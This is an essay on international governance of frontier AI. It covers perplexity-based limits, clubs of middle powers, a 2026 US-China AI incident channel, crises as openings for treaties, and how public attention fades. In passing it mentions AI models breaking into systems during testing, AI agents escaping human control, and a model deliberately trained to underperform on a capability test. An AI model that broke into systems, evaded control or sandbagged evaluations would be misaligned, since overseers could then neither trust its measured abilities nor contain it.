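A model that gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so an upper limit on capability would correspond to a minimum perplexity.

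Perplexity is attractive because it is a single figure that a computer can calculate in the same way for every model, without anyone judging whether an answer is good. The companies would still have to settle some details, such as how to allow for models that split text into tokens differently. Two models that predict a passage equally well would score 4 and 2 if the first used half as many tokens as the second. Measuring prediction per character instead of per token would solve this.

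It is harder to say where the limit should be. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of that time beat people at this task, so human ability, which might seem an obvious limit, is far behind today's models on this scale. Any limit ahead of today's models would be an arbitrary number.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model can become much better at hacking or research without predicting ordinary text any better. A company might also train a model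 to do badly on the reference text while keeping its other skills.

Kaplan's objections seem to rule out perplexity as the only limit. A broad set of tests would follow capability more closely, but companies could argue over every test and its weight, and the proposal would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. One compromise would be to use perplexity only as a trigger for closer examination. Companies could still improve their models by other means without setting it off, so the examiners would need a second trigger, perhaps the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning.

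### Clubs that reward their members

A club offers its members something that outsiders can't have. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without that minimum price. In his model of 15 world regions, the only groups that were stable without tariffs cut emissions very little. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff couldn't sustain a full club. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in trade, where deeper commitments needed heavier punishment.

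Thomas Hale, a political scientist, doubts that penalties are always necessary. His *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) argues that free-riding is a smaller obstacle when acting brings benefits at home, when states differ in how much they want to act, and when early action makes later action cheaper. German solar subsidies, for example, helped create a market that lowered the price of panels for everyone. Under these conditions, institutions should help willing states start and make it easy for others to follow.

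Hale's argument applies well to testing AI models. Britain gains from knowing what a model can do even if no other country tests it, and the next institute can reuse the British tests. The argument applies much less well to limits on development, because a state that slows its developers doesn't create anything that makes slowing easier for others, and it may increase the gains for those who continue.

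A club can also have a critical mass. Suppose an agreement's rules impose a burden of 3 units on each state, while joining gives a state 1 unit of benefit from greater safety at home and 0.5 for every state already in the club, for example through shared test results. A state then gains by joining only if the club already has at least five members, so the first five need some other reason to join. If members can also impose a penalty of 1 on each outsider, three members are enough to make joining worthwhile.

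### Whether middle powers could form one

The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of the world's economic output. They could require a shared safety test and incident reports from any company that sells AI in their markets. Most developers would probably accept one test for access to so many customers, especially if it replaced six separate ones. Some of these countries also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use.

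They probably could not use this power against Washington. Their businesses depend on American models, which Washington has already shown it can withhold. The EU has also just joined Pax Silica. Developers can withhold their products too, as Meta did in 2024 when it declined to release a new model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Nordhaus's model leaves out this kind of retaliation, which would be the main danger for an AI club without the United States.

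China might not welcome such a club either. In November a journalist asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She objected to drawing ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive "small circles", as 曾 reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China could raise the same objection to a club of middle powers, though it might mind less if the club admitted any country that met its standards.

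Sales rules also apply only once a model reaches the market, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened earlier, during testing. Middle powers could still form a useful club for testing models, reporting incidents and sharing scarce staff, and the United States and China might later copy its rules. But only those two countries can limit how fast others develop frontier models.

### The agreement between Trump and Xi

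The American and Chinese governments took a first step together during trade talks in September 2026, after weeks of public alarm about AI. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a channel for communication and not a treaty, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said that restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment were not up for discussion.

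Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published their results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. They are almost the same:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
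| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange because they had already held one. China's commerce ministry counted the September trade round as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" instead. The difference is probably harmless, unless someone later argues that a channel for superintelligence doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

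The governments left more important questions open. Neither said what counts as an incident or what a notification should contain, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

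The threshold matters because reporting an accident embarrasses a government and reveals secrets. Suppose this does the government 1 unit of harm, while a false accusation of attack does it 10. The government is better off reporting only if the chance of an accusation is above 10%. So it will report an AI agent that breaks into the other country's networks, but not one that nearly escapes from a laboratory at home.

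That would be enough for Bessent's proposal, which was to stop each side from misreading the other, but not for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary argues that governments need a record of incidents to learn how the risks develop. It proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly they must do so, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

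Staffing matters because a channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Filling in the details can also take years, and the eight years it took for the Cold War hotline would be far too long for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation.

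### What happened in November

Plans for the November exchange developed slowly. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

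Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit. Their governments described the discussion of AI differently. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump told NBC that the two sides thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

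A day later Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Like "no gas", this rule takes only a few words to state, although the two sides could still argue over what "involved" and "major" mean. It also goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account contains only the general phrase about human control, so the American side is the only source for the military rule.

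The promised exchange took place only if the presidents' own conversation counts as one. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as set for that month, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

This is thin evidence of momentum. The military rule, if China confirms it, would be a second, more demanding step. The presidents also discussed AI even though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Keeping chips out of the AI talks probably helped, but it also means that the United States can't offer what China most wants in return for a harder commitment.

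The agreement gives other countries no way to join. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China said it would keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to 玉渊谭天 that California could start on a smaller scale by building trust and rules with China, and that others could adopt them later. States can't make treaties under the US Constitution, but California has jurisdiction over several leading AI developers.

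### Whether easy steps replace harder ones

In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, defended starting with easy subjects. He thought farm trade could produce results and build trust before the US and Chinese governments turned to AI and chips. Within AI, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests beginning with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

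The objection is that leaders who have signed an easy agreement can claim to have dealt with the problem. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested a version of this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). In six experiments, people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers suggest that the mild measure gave people false hope of a painless solution. The experiments used survey choices rather than negotiations between governments, but one involved people with policymaking experience.

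Mild first agreements have had different results. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in the chemicals that damage it, but the Montreal Protocol, adopted two and a half years later, did. The 1992 climate convention was also mild, and global emissions were still rising three decades later. The ozone problem was easier to solve in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much the first agreement contributed in either case.

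Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that cooperation becomes deeper when a few committed states set demanding rules and admit others later than when everyone joins at the start, because reluctant founders weaken the rules for all. This favours starting with a small group over a universal declaration. For frontier AI, though, the two states that must be among the founders are themselves reluctant, so their first agreement will probably be shallow whatever its design.

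The objection also assumes that a stricter agreement was possible. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so the incident channel probably didn't displace a limit on development. It could still displace smaller efforts, such as support for the UN's work, if Washington treats talks with Beijing as a substitute for working with other countries.

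An easy step is most valuable when it produces something the harder one will need. To limit dangerous models, the United States and China would have to agree on which events are serious, and both would need officials who know each other and can judge technical evidence. The channel could provide all of this, but only if the governments settle the details they left open. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, already wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the tax recovered when the researchers told people that the mild measure would achieve little and made the tax seem less costly. Governments could likewise say plainly that a telephone line does little to make AI safer.

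## Crises as openings for agreement

The agreement between Trump and Xi in September 2026 came after weeks of public alarm about AI. Some researchers expect most international rules on AI to arise like this, in response to a shock, because governments won't accept them beforehand. They draw on two ideas from political science, the focusing event and the policy window.

### Focusing events and policy windows

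A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or scare that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s by studying how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American politics. In his definition, the event must be sudden and rare, and it must do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn about the event at about the same time, which makes it hard for insiders to play the problem down before others can organise.

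Attention alone doesn't produce a new rule. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, John Kingdon found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may work for years on a proposal that no politician wants, while politicians may be eager to act on a problem that nobody has a workable way to solve. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and a measure that was politically impossible can pass.

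Windows can close because people believe they have dealt with the problem, give up after a failed attempt, or turn their attention to another event. They can also close when the officials who cared leave office. Kingdon therefore stressed the role of "policy entrepreneurs", who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes up.

Kingdon and Birkland were writing about one country, but a treaty requires policy windows to open in several countries at once. If a shock opens a three-month window in both Washington and Beijing, but Beijing's opens two months later, negotiators have only one month when both governments are willing to act.

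### Why a crisis might break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House in March 2026, apply these ideas to AI. They start from the premise that governments can't currently agree on binding rules in advance. Their reasons largely match Leicht's: neither leading power gains enough from a treaty, and middle powers want access to AI more than they want to restrict it, which better-designed summits won't change.

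The second premise is that a severe crisis would create an opening for agreement. In normal times, a ministry or company that would lose from a rule can usually block it, because the harm from doing nothing is uncertain and in the future. In a crisis, that harm becomes immediate, leaders have less time, and power shifts to the few people who can act.

A crisis could also change what a government wants. In the two-state example, a government might value victory at 5, mutual restraint at 4 and catastrophe at 0. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, it would race whatever its rival did. If an accident then convinced it that the risk was 30%, racing alone would be worth only 3.5, less than mutual restraint. With the other payoffs unchanged, the government would now hold back if it were at least 80% sure that its rival would too.

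The third premise is that the outcome depends on four factors:

- **Framing.** Governments need to see the event as a shared international threat and not as one company's mistake.
- **Authority.** Someone whom others accept as legitimate has to be able to decide quickly.
- **Existing institutions.** Laws, forums and emergency procedures need to be in place already, since crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
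- **Incentives.** Enough of the important players must gain from the new rules to keep them once the emergency is over.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from this that a crisis is most likely to lead to agreement when it has an obvious cause, hurts all the major powers about equally, and occurs in a field where people already trust the experts. By this standard, an AI failure that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai would be more likely to lead to rules than an accident with an autonomous weapon.

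The first premise is a little too strong. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before either had stationed any there. But neither gave up much that it wanted, whereas limits on frontier AI would require both leading powers to give up a great deal.

### Leicht's case for narrow deals

Leicht also expects governments to act only after something has happened, but he expects future agreements to be "narrow, transactional, and reactive". He thinks there will be many small openings instead of one large one, and names four possible triggers: criminals or terrorists using AI in ways that threaten states, dangerous systems reaching rogue actors, a race that becomes too expensive for its leaders, and economic disruption that causes mass migration. Some dangers may never produce an opening, and so would never come under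 international rules.

His preferred model is the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one danger from one country, and Russia and China supported it even though the United States had led the effort. The United States withdrew in 2018, which shows how fragile such deals can be.

Leicht expects presidents and prime ministers to settle the terms themselves, in late-night meetings with hastily assembled advisers and with no time to set up a new organisation. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to strengthen institutions now so that a crisis can lead to a broad and lasting agreement. Both would draft texts in advance, but they disagree about how much those texts can cover.

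### Four precedents

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 as examples. Leicht cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

| | What existed beforehand | How long action took | What governments agreed | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The IAEA and its voluntary guidelines | 5 months for two treaties; 8 years for a third | Notification and emergency help, then general safety duties | All three treaties are in force |
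| Financial crisis, worst from September 2008 | The Basel Committee of bank regulators, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | 2 months to a leaders' summit; 27 months to new bank rules | A stronger oversight board and higher capital requirements | Yes, though some countries have delayed the last parts |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Voluntary UN norms from 2015; Britain's new cybersecurity centre | No new international agreement that year | Little internationally; reforms within Britain | The norms remain voluntary, and states still break them |
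| Naval arms race after 1918 | An American proposal; no standing body | 3 years to a conference; under 3 months of talks | Limits on large warships | Until the end of 1936 |

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until monitors in Sweden picked up the radiation two days later. That summer, experts drafted two treaties in four weeks, working from guidelines the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. Governments adopted both on 26 September 1986, and one took effect a month later.

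These treaties required little. A country must tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and members must make it easier to send help. A treaty on how safely countries run their reactors came only in 1994, and it relies mainly on governments reviewing each other's reports. So the disaster quickly led to light duties that had already been drafted, as Leicht would expect, while broader and more demanding ones took eight years.

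The financial crisis is better evidence for broad reform. The finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, had met since 1999. Its leaders held their first summit two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In April 2009 they turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators had worked together since 1974, published the Basel III rules in December 2010. These raised the minimum for a bank's best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%.

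Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success to four conditions that held at once: every major economy was suffering, regulators understood how the damage spread, institutions existed, and emergency powers let officials act fast. They also note that poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too. Each country puts Basel III, which isn't a treaty, into its own law, and Britain and the EU were still postponing parts of it in 2025.

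WannaCry is the weakest of the four cases for Wilkinson and colleagues' argument. The malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock their files. It disrupted British hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it responds to such attacks, and its National Cyber Security Centre, founded the year before, gained standing. They say the attack also helped to clarify which targets are off limits for states, but the norms on this dated from 2015, and they concede that international results were minimal. In June 2017, six weeks after the attack, a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity ended its talks without agreeing on a report.

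The naval treaty followed changes in the cost of the naval race and the mood in Washington, rather than a sudden event. The First World War had been over for three years. In Kingdon's terms, politics opened the window, and a proposal was ready. On the first day of the conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap, 66 in all. They signed a treaty less than three months later. It ended the competition in battleships, but navies went on competing in cruisers, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

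The precedents suggest that Leicht is right about fields in which governments share few institutions, and that Wilkinson and colleagues are right about fields in which regulators already know and trust each other. AI is closer to the first kind, since its network of testing institutes dates from 2024 and excludes China. The Basel Committee, by contrast, had existed for 34 years when Lehman Brothers failed.

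### A crisis that produced no treaty

Studying only crises that led to rules can make crises look more effective than they are. Suppose that 50 serious accidents over a century led to ten treaties. A researcher who studied only the treaties would find an accident behind every one and miss the 40 accidents that led to no treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues partly guard against this by including COVID-19, which they consider a failure, and by mentioning climate change.

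The Fukushima disaster is a closer comparison with Chernobyl because both involved the nuclear power industry and the IAEA. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three Japanese reactors. The IAEA's members adopted a voluntary action plan that September. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 safety treaty to require stricter standards for new reactors and upgrades to old ones where reasonably possible. The United States and Russia, which both had many old reactors, opposed the amendment. In February 2015, almost four years after the accident, the treaty's members settled for a non-binding declaration.

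Governments had a respected agency, plenty of experts and a drafted text, and nobody disputed the cause of the accident. But their incentives were not aligned, because the amendment could have imposed heavy costs on some of the most powerful members. This supports the fourth factor on Chatham House's list and is discouraging for AI, where the countries that would lose the most from limits on development are again the most powerful ones.

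### The alarm of September 2026

The events of September 2026 offer a test of these arguments on AI itself, because Wilkinson and colleagues had published their four factors six months earlier. The alarm had several causes, including the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the summer. Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). A senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote that there was a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

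Other headlines concerned America's enemies, and Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, read some of them to a panel in Washington on 11 September. According to one, Iran had used Anthropic's AI to target American warships. According to another, the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had used it to try to build ballistic missiles. Members of Congress were hurriedly drafting bills. Hendrix remarked that any of these stories would once have dominated the news for weeks, but that each now disappeared from discussion almost immediately.

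Amodei published his call for a slowdown the next day. He warned that large numbers of AI agents outside human control might overrun the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the plan he set out then. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which didn't depend on anyone else.

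ABC News reported that Anthropic had announced a precautionary slowdown and that Altman had also scaled back OpenAI's development. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure from other American companies "should justify recklessness". The two announcements came within weeks of each other, as one would expect if each company was more willing to slow down when its rival did. But outsiders had no agreed way to measure either slowdown, and neither company promised to maintain its slowdown if others pressed ahead.

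On 23 September, Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the UN Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Bengio told the council that none of its members could contain the threat by itself.

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime. Much of the wording came from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had joined by then. But the United States and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI, and Reuters described them as still divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails.

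### What governments did next

Fears of catastrophe had pushed AI to the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that, besides an incident channel and further talks on AI, the two leaders planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu saw no major breakthroughs in the results.

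Four days after Xi's visit ended, six American companies signed the White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as a one-page document that makes self-regulation the government's response to a series of alarming safety failures. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying what they might contain. Amodei called it only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

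Some of this might have happened without the alarm. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and the American government had arranged voluntary access to unreleased models in May and June. But the alarm probably did make action easier. EY, a consultancy, notes that the White House shelved an earlier draft of the June order after officials and companies objected that it could hold back innovation, whereas in September the president brought six rival companies together within weeks.

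By early December, however, the alarm had led to no new international rule that bound a developer. The exchange planned for November had shrunk to a conversation between the presidents, and on 30 November Amodei was still setting out principles for legislation. He proposed risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some of its training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The EU's AI Office had the strongest legal powers to question the companies about the break-ins, and it had gained those powers in August under a law passed two years earlier.

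This result fits the four factors fairly well. The framing was mixed, since rogue agents threaten everyone but Iranian use of American AI is an argument for keeping the technology from rivals. Congress, the White House and the UN all claimed some authority, but the strongest legal tools stayed with the one institution that already had them. Incentives had hardly changed. Trump told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and ABC News quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University as saying that the value both countries place on AI in competing with each other makes aggressive joint action very difficult. As Leicht predicted, the two presidents dealt with each other directly and reached a narrow agreement.

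Companies with proposals ready benefited from the opening. Amodei had called for outside evaluators on 12 September, and the accord of 29 September included them. Proposals to control the pace of development were much less specific in September and faced much more opposition, so it's impossible to say whether better drafting would have helped them.

### Whether a warning is enough

None of the harm reported in September was on the scale of Chernobyl. An event can still focus attention, by Birkland's definition, if it reveals that something worse could happen, and some past events have done this.

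The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 killed very few people, but it brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline eight months later and on the partial test ban the month after that. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, before anyone could identify large numbers of victims, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The discovery added urgency to talks already under way, though scientists hadn't yet settled what caused the hole.

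The nuclear industry has had both a warning and a disaster. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, releasing little radiation. By the end of that year, American power companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Internationally, governments adopted only voluntary IAEA guidelines, in 1984 and 1985. They made notification of nuclear accidents compulsory only after Chernobyl.

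A warning can therefore be enough to prompt domestic reforms and international steps that demand little of governments, and this is roughly what happened in September 2026. Warnings have led rivals to accept real limits when their leaders felt the danger themselves. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, had both spent thirteen days wondering whether they were about to start a nuclear war. In September 2026, the people who sounded most frightened were AI researchers and company executives, while Trump played down the need to slow development.

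Repeated warnings may also lose their force. Leicht thinks the chance of a "wake-up call" falls as officials get used to rapid progress in AI. Congress reacted quickly in September, which is evidence against this view, at least for the United States.

### Dangers of relying on a crisis

Rules that governments write in a hurry may be bad. Leicht's example is the Treaty of Versailles. In 1919 the victorious leaders wanted to punish Germany and sidelined the experts who warned against it, which contributed to the collapse of German democracy. The Security Council's 2001 counter-terrorism resolution didn't define terrorism, and human-rights groups have since accused governments of using it against peaceful opponents. Emergency measures on AI could do similar damage if, for example, they gave a government lasting control over which models its citizens may use.

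An expiry date would limit the harm, because governments would have to reconsider the rule when they were calmer. But it would also give opponents an easy way to end a good rule. A compulsory review after a year or two, with the rule staying in force meanwhile, seems a reasonable compromise.

A crisis can also divide rivals. In the two-state example, the accident that raised a government's estimate of the risk to 30% made it willing to hold back, but only if it was at least 80% sure that the other side would too. If the two governments blame each other for the accident, that confidence may drop to 50%, and both will keep racing despite being more frightened. Wilkinson and colleagues see disputes over the origin of COVID-19 as one reason countries cooperated so badly.

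Blame would be especially hard to assign after an AI disaster. If someone in a third country used a Chinese open model on American servers to attack a European power grid, each government could find a reason to blame another. Even after the simpler WannaCry attack, the United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea.

The most serious risk of waiting for a crisis is that the first great AI disaster might leave nobody able to make rules afterwards. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a serious but survivable accident and a 5% chance of an irreversible one. If these risks stay constant, there is roughly an 80% chance that the survivable accident comes first. But most crises don't lead to effective rules. If only one survivable accident in five does, the chance of getting effective rules before an irreversible disaster falls to about 44%. These numbers are invented,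 but they illustrate how much a strategy of waiting depends on early warnings and on governments using them well.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". They would prefer governments to agree before a crisis, and they want to prepare for one only because they doubt governments will do so. Someone less pessimistic about prevention could still accept most of their preparations, which would be useful whether or not governments agree first.

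### What could be ready beforehand

The most obvious way to prepare for a crisis is to draft an agreement beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to gases that warm the climate. Governments could adopt it fairly quickly once the politics changed, because a full draft had existed for years. They recommend fixing the basic duties and definitions of an AI agreement in advance and making the rest modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis. Leicht wants "proposals 'in the drawer'" that use the ordinary language of the field concerned, such as security or labour policy, and that leaders can adopt in part.

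A modular text on AI accidents might look like this:

| Part | When it would apply | What governments could settle now |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | An AI agent breaks into systems in another country | Contacts, a deadline in hours and a standard form |
| Evidence | Any notified incident | Which records developers must keep, and for how long |
| Joint investigation | Serious damage, or a dispute about its cause | A list of experts and a laboratory that both sides accept |
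| Suspension of a model | Investigators find that it is still dangerous | Who can order it, for how long, and how to appeal |
| Limits on training | Governments agree that the danger goes beyond one model | Definitions and methods of checking |

The later parts are more burdensome, so governments would probably adopt them only after a severe crisis. The last part could leave the limit blank, because scientists can't yet say where it should be. But they can work out in advance how inspectors would measure it. Otherwise, that work would take up much of the period after a crisis when governments are willing to agree.

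Agreed triggers would reduce arguments about whether a crisis has begun. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a system regulators introduced after the financial crisis. It scores the world's largest banks on their importance, and any bank above a certain score automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. AI triggers would be harder to write because nobody has a comparable measure of danger. Leicht's doubts about conditional commitments also apply, since a government may go back on its promise as the condition comes closer to being met. A trigger that only requires officials to meet within 48 hours is easier to accept than one that requires a developer to stop, and it would still save time.

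Governments also need to prepare emergency powers at home, because a government that promises to suspend a model must be able to order its developer to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues want such powers to come with clear conditions for when they take effect, court supervision and public reporting, so that officials can't use a crisis as an excuse to keep them. They also ask developers to build in ways to stop a system quickly. This works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

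Naming contacts in advance is the easiest way to prepare for a crisis. After WannaCry, specialists in companies and government shared information through people they already knew, often faster than official procedures would have allowed. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the network of AI institutes could host emergency teams from allied countries. Such teams might work well for an accident in Europe, but China would have little reason to trust their account of an accident involving an American model. In that case, the American and Chinese governments would need investigators both had accepted beforehand, perhaps from Singapore or Switzerland, which Wilkinson and colleagues list among the countries able to offer neutral ground.

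Exercises can test whether any of this works. Officials from two governments could act out an incident in which an AI agent damages a port, with each side receiving different and partly wrong information. They would find out whether the phone numbers are right, whether the person who answers has the authority to share evidence, and whether both sides mean the same thing by "incident".

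## Keeping governments' attention after the first agreement

Governments can open an incident channel or draft an emergency text within weeks of a scare. Officials then have to staff the channel and revise the text for years, mostly while the leaders who ordered the work are busy with other things. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how interest in a problem fades, mainly in American domestic politics. Two environmental treaties offer evidence on how this kind of work can continue after interest fades.

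### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, who is not the George Downs of the debate on compliance. He argued that the American public's interest in a domestic problem usually goes through five stages:

1. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
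3. People gradually learn that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually reaching the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

The third stage explains most of this. At first people believe that leaders can fix the problem without asking much of anyone, but then they discover that the problem comes partly from arrangements they benefit from. Americans who wanted less smog, for example, also wanted to keep buying cars.

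Journalists' need for fresh stories speeds up the decline in attention. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who describes how coverage surges after a shooting and then falls unless new events sustain it. He adds that the media find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle, and that these tend to hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement. Frontier AI fits the first two fairly well, since few people have suffered serious harm from it and some of the world's richest companies would lose from limits on it. It fits the third badly because new models keep making news, so attention to AI should revive more often than attention to poverty did.

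Downs thought conditions were usually worst before the public noticed them, but the danger from frontier AI may keep growing after the public loses interest. A lapse in attention could therefore do more harm than in his examples.

### Evidence for and against the cycle

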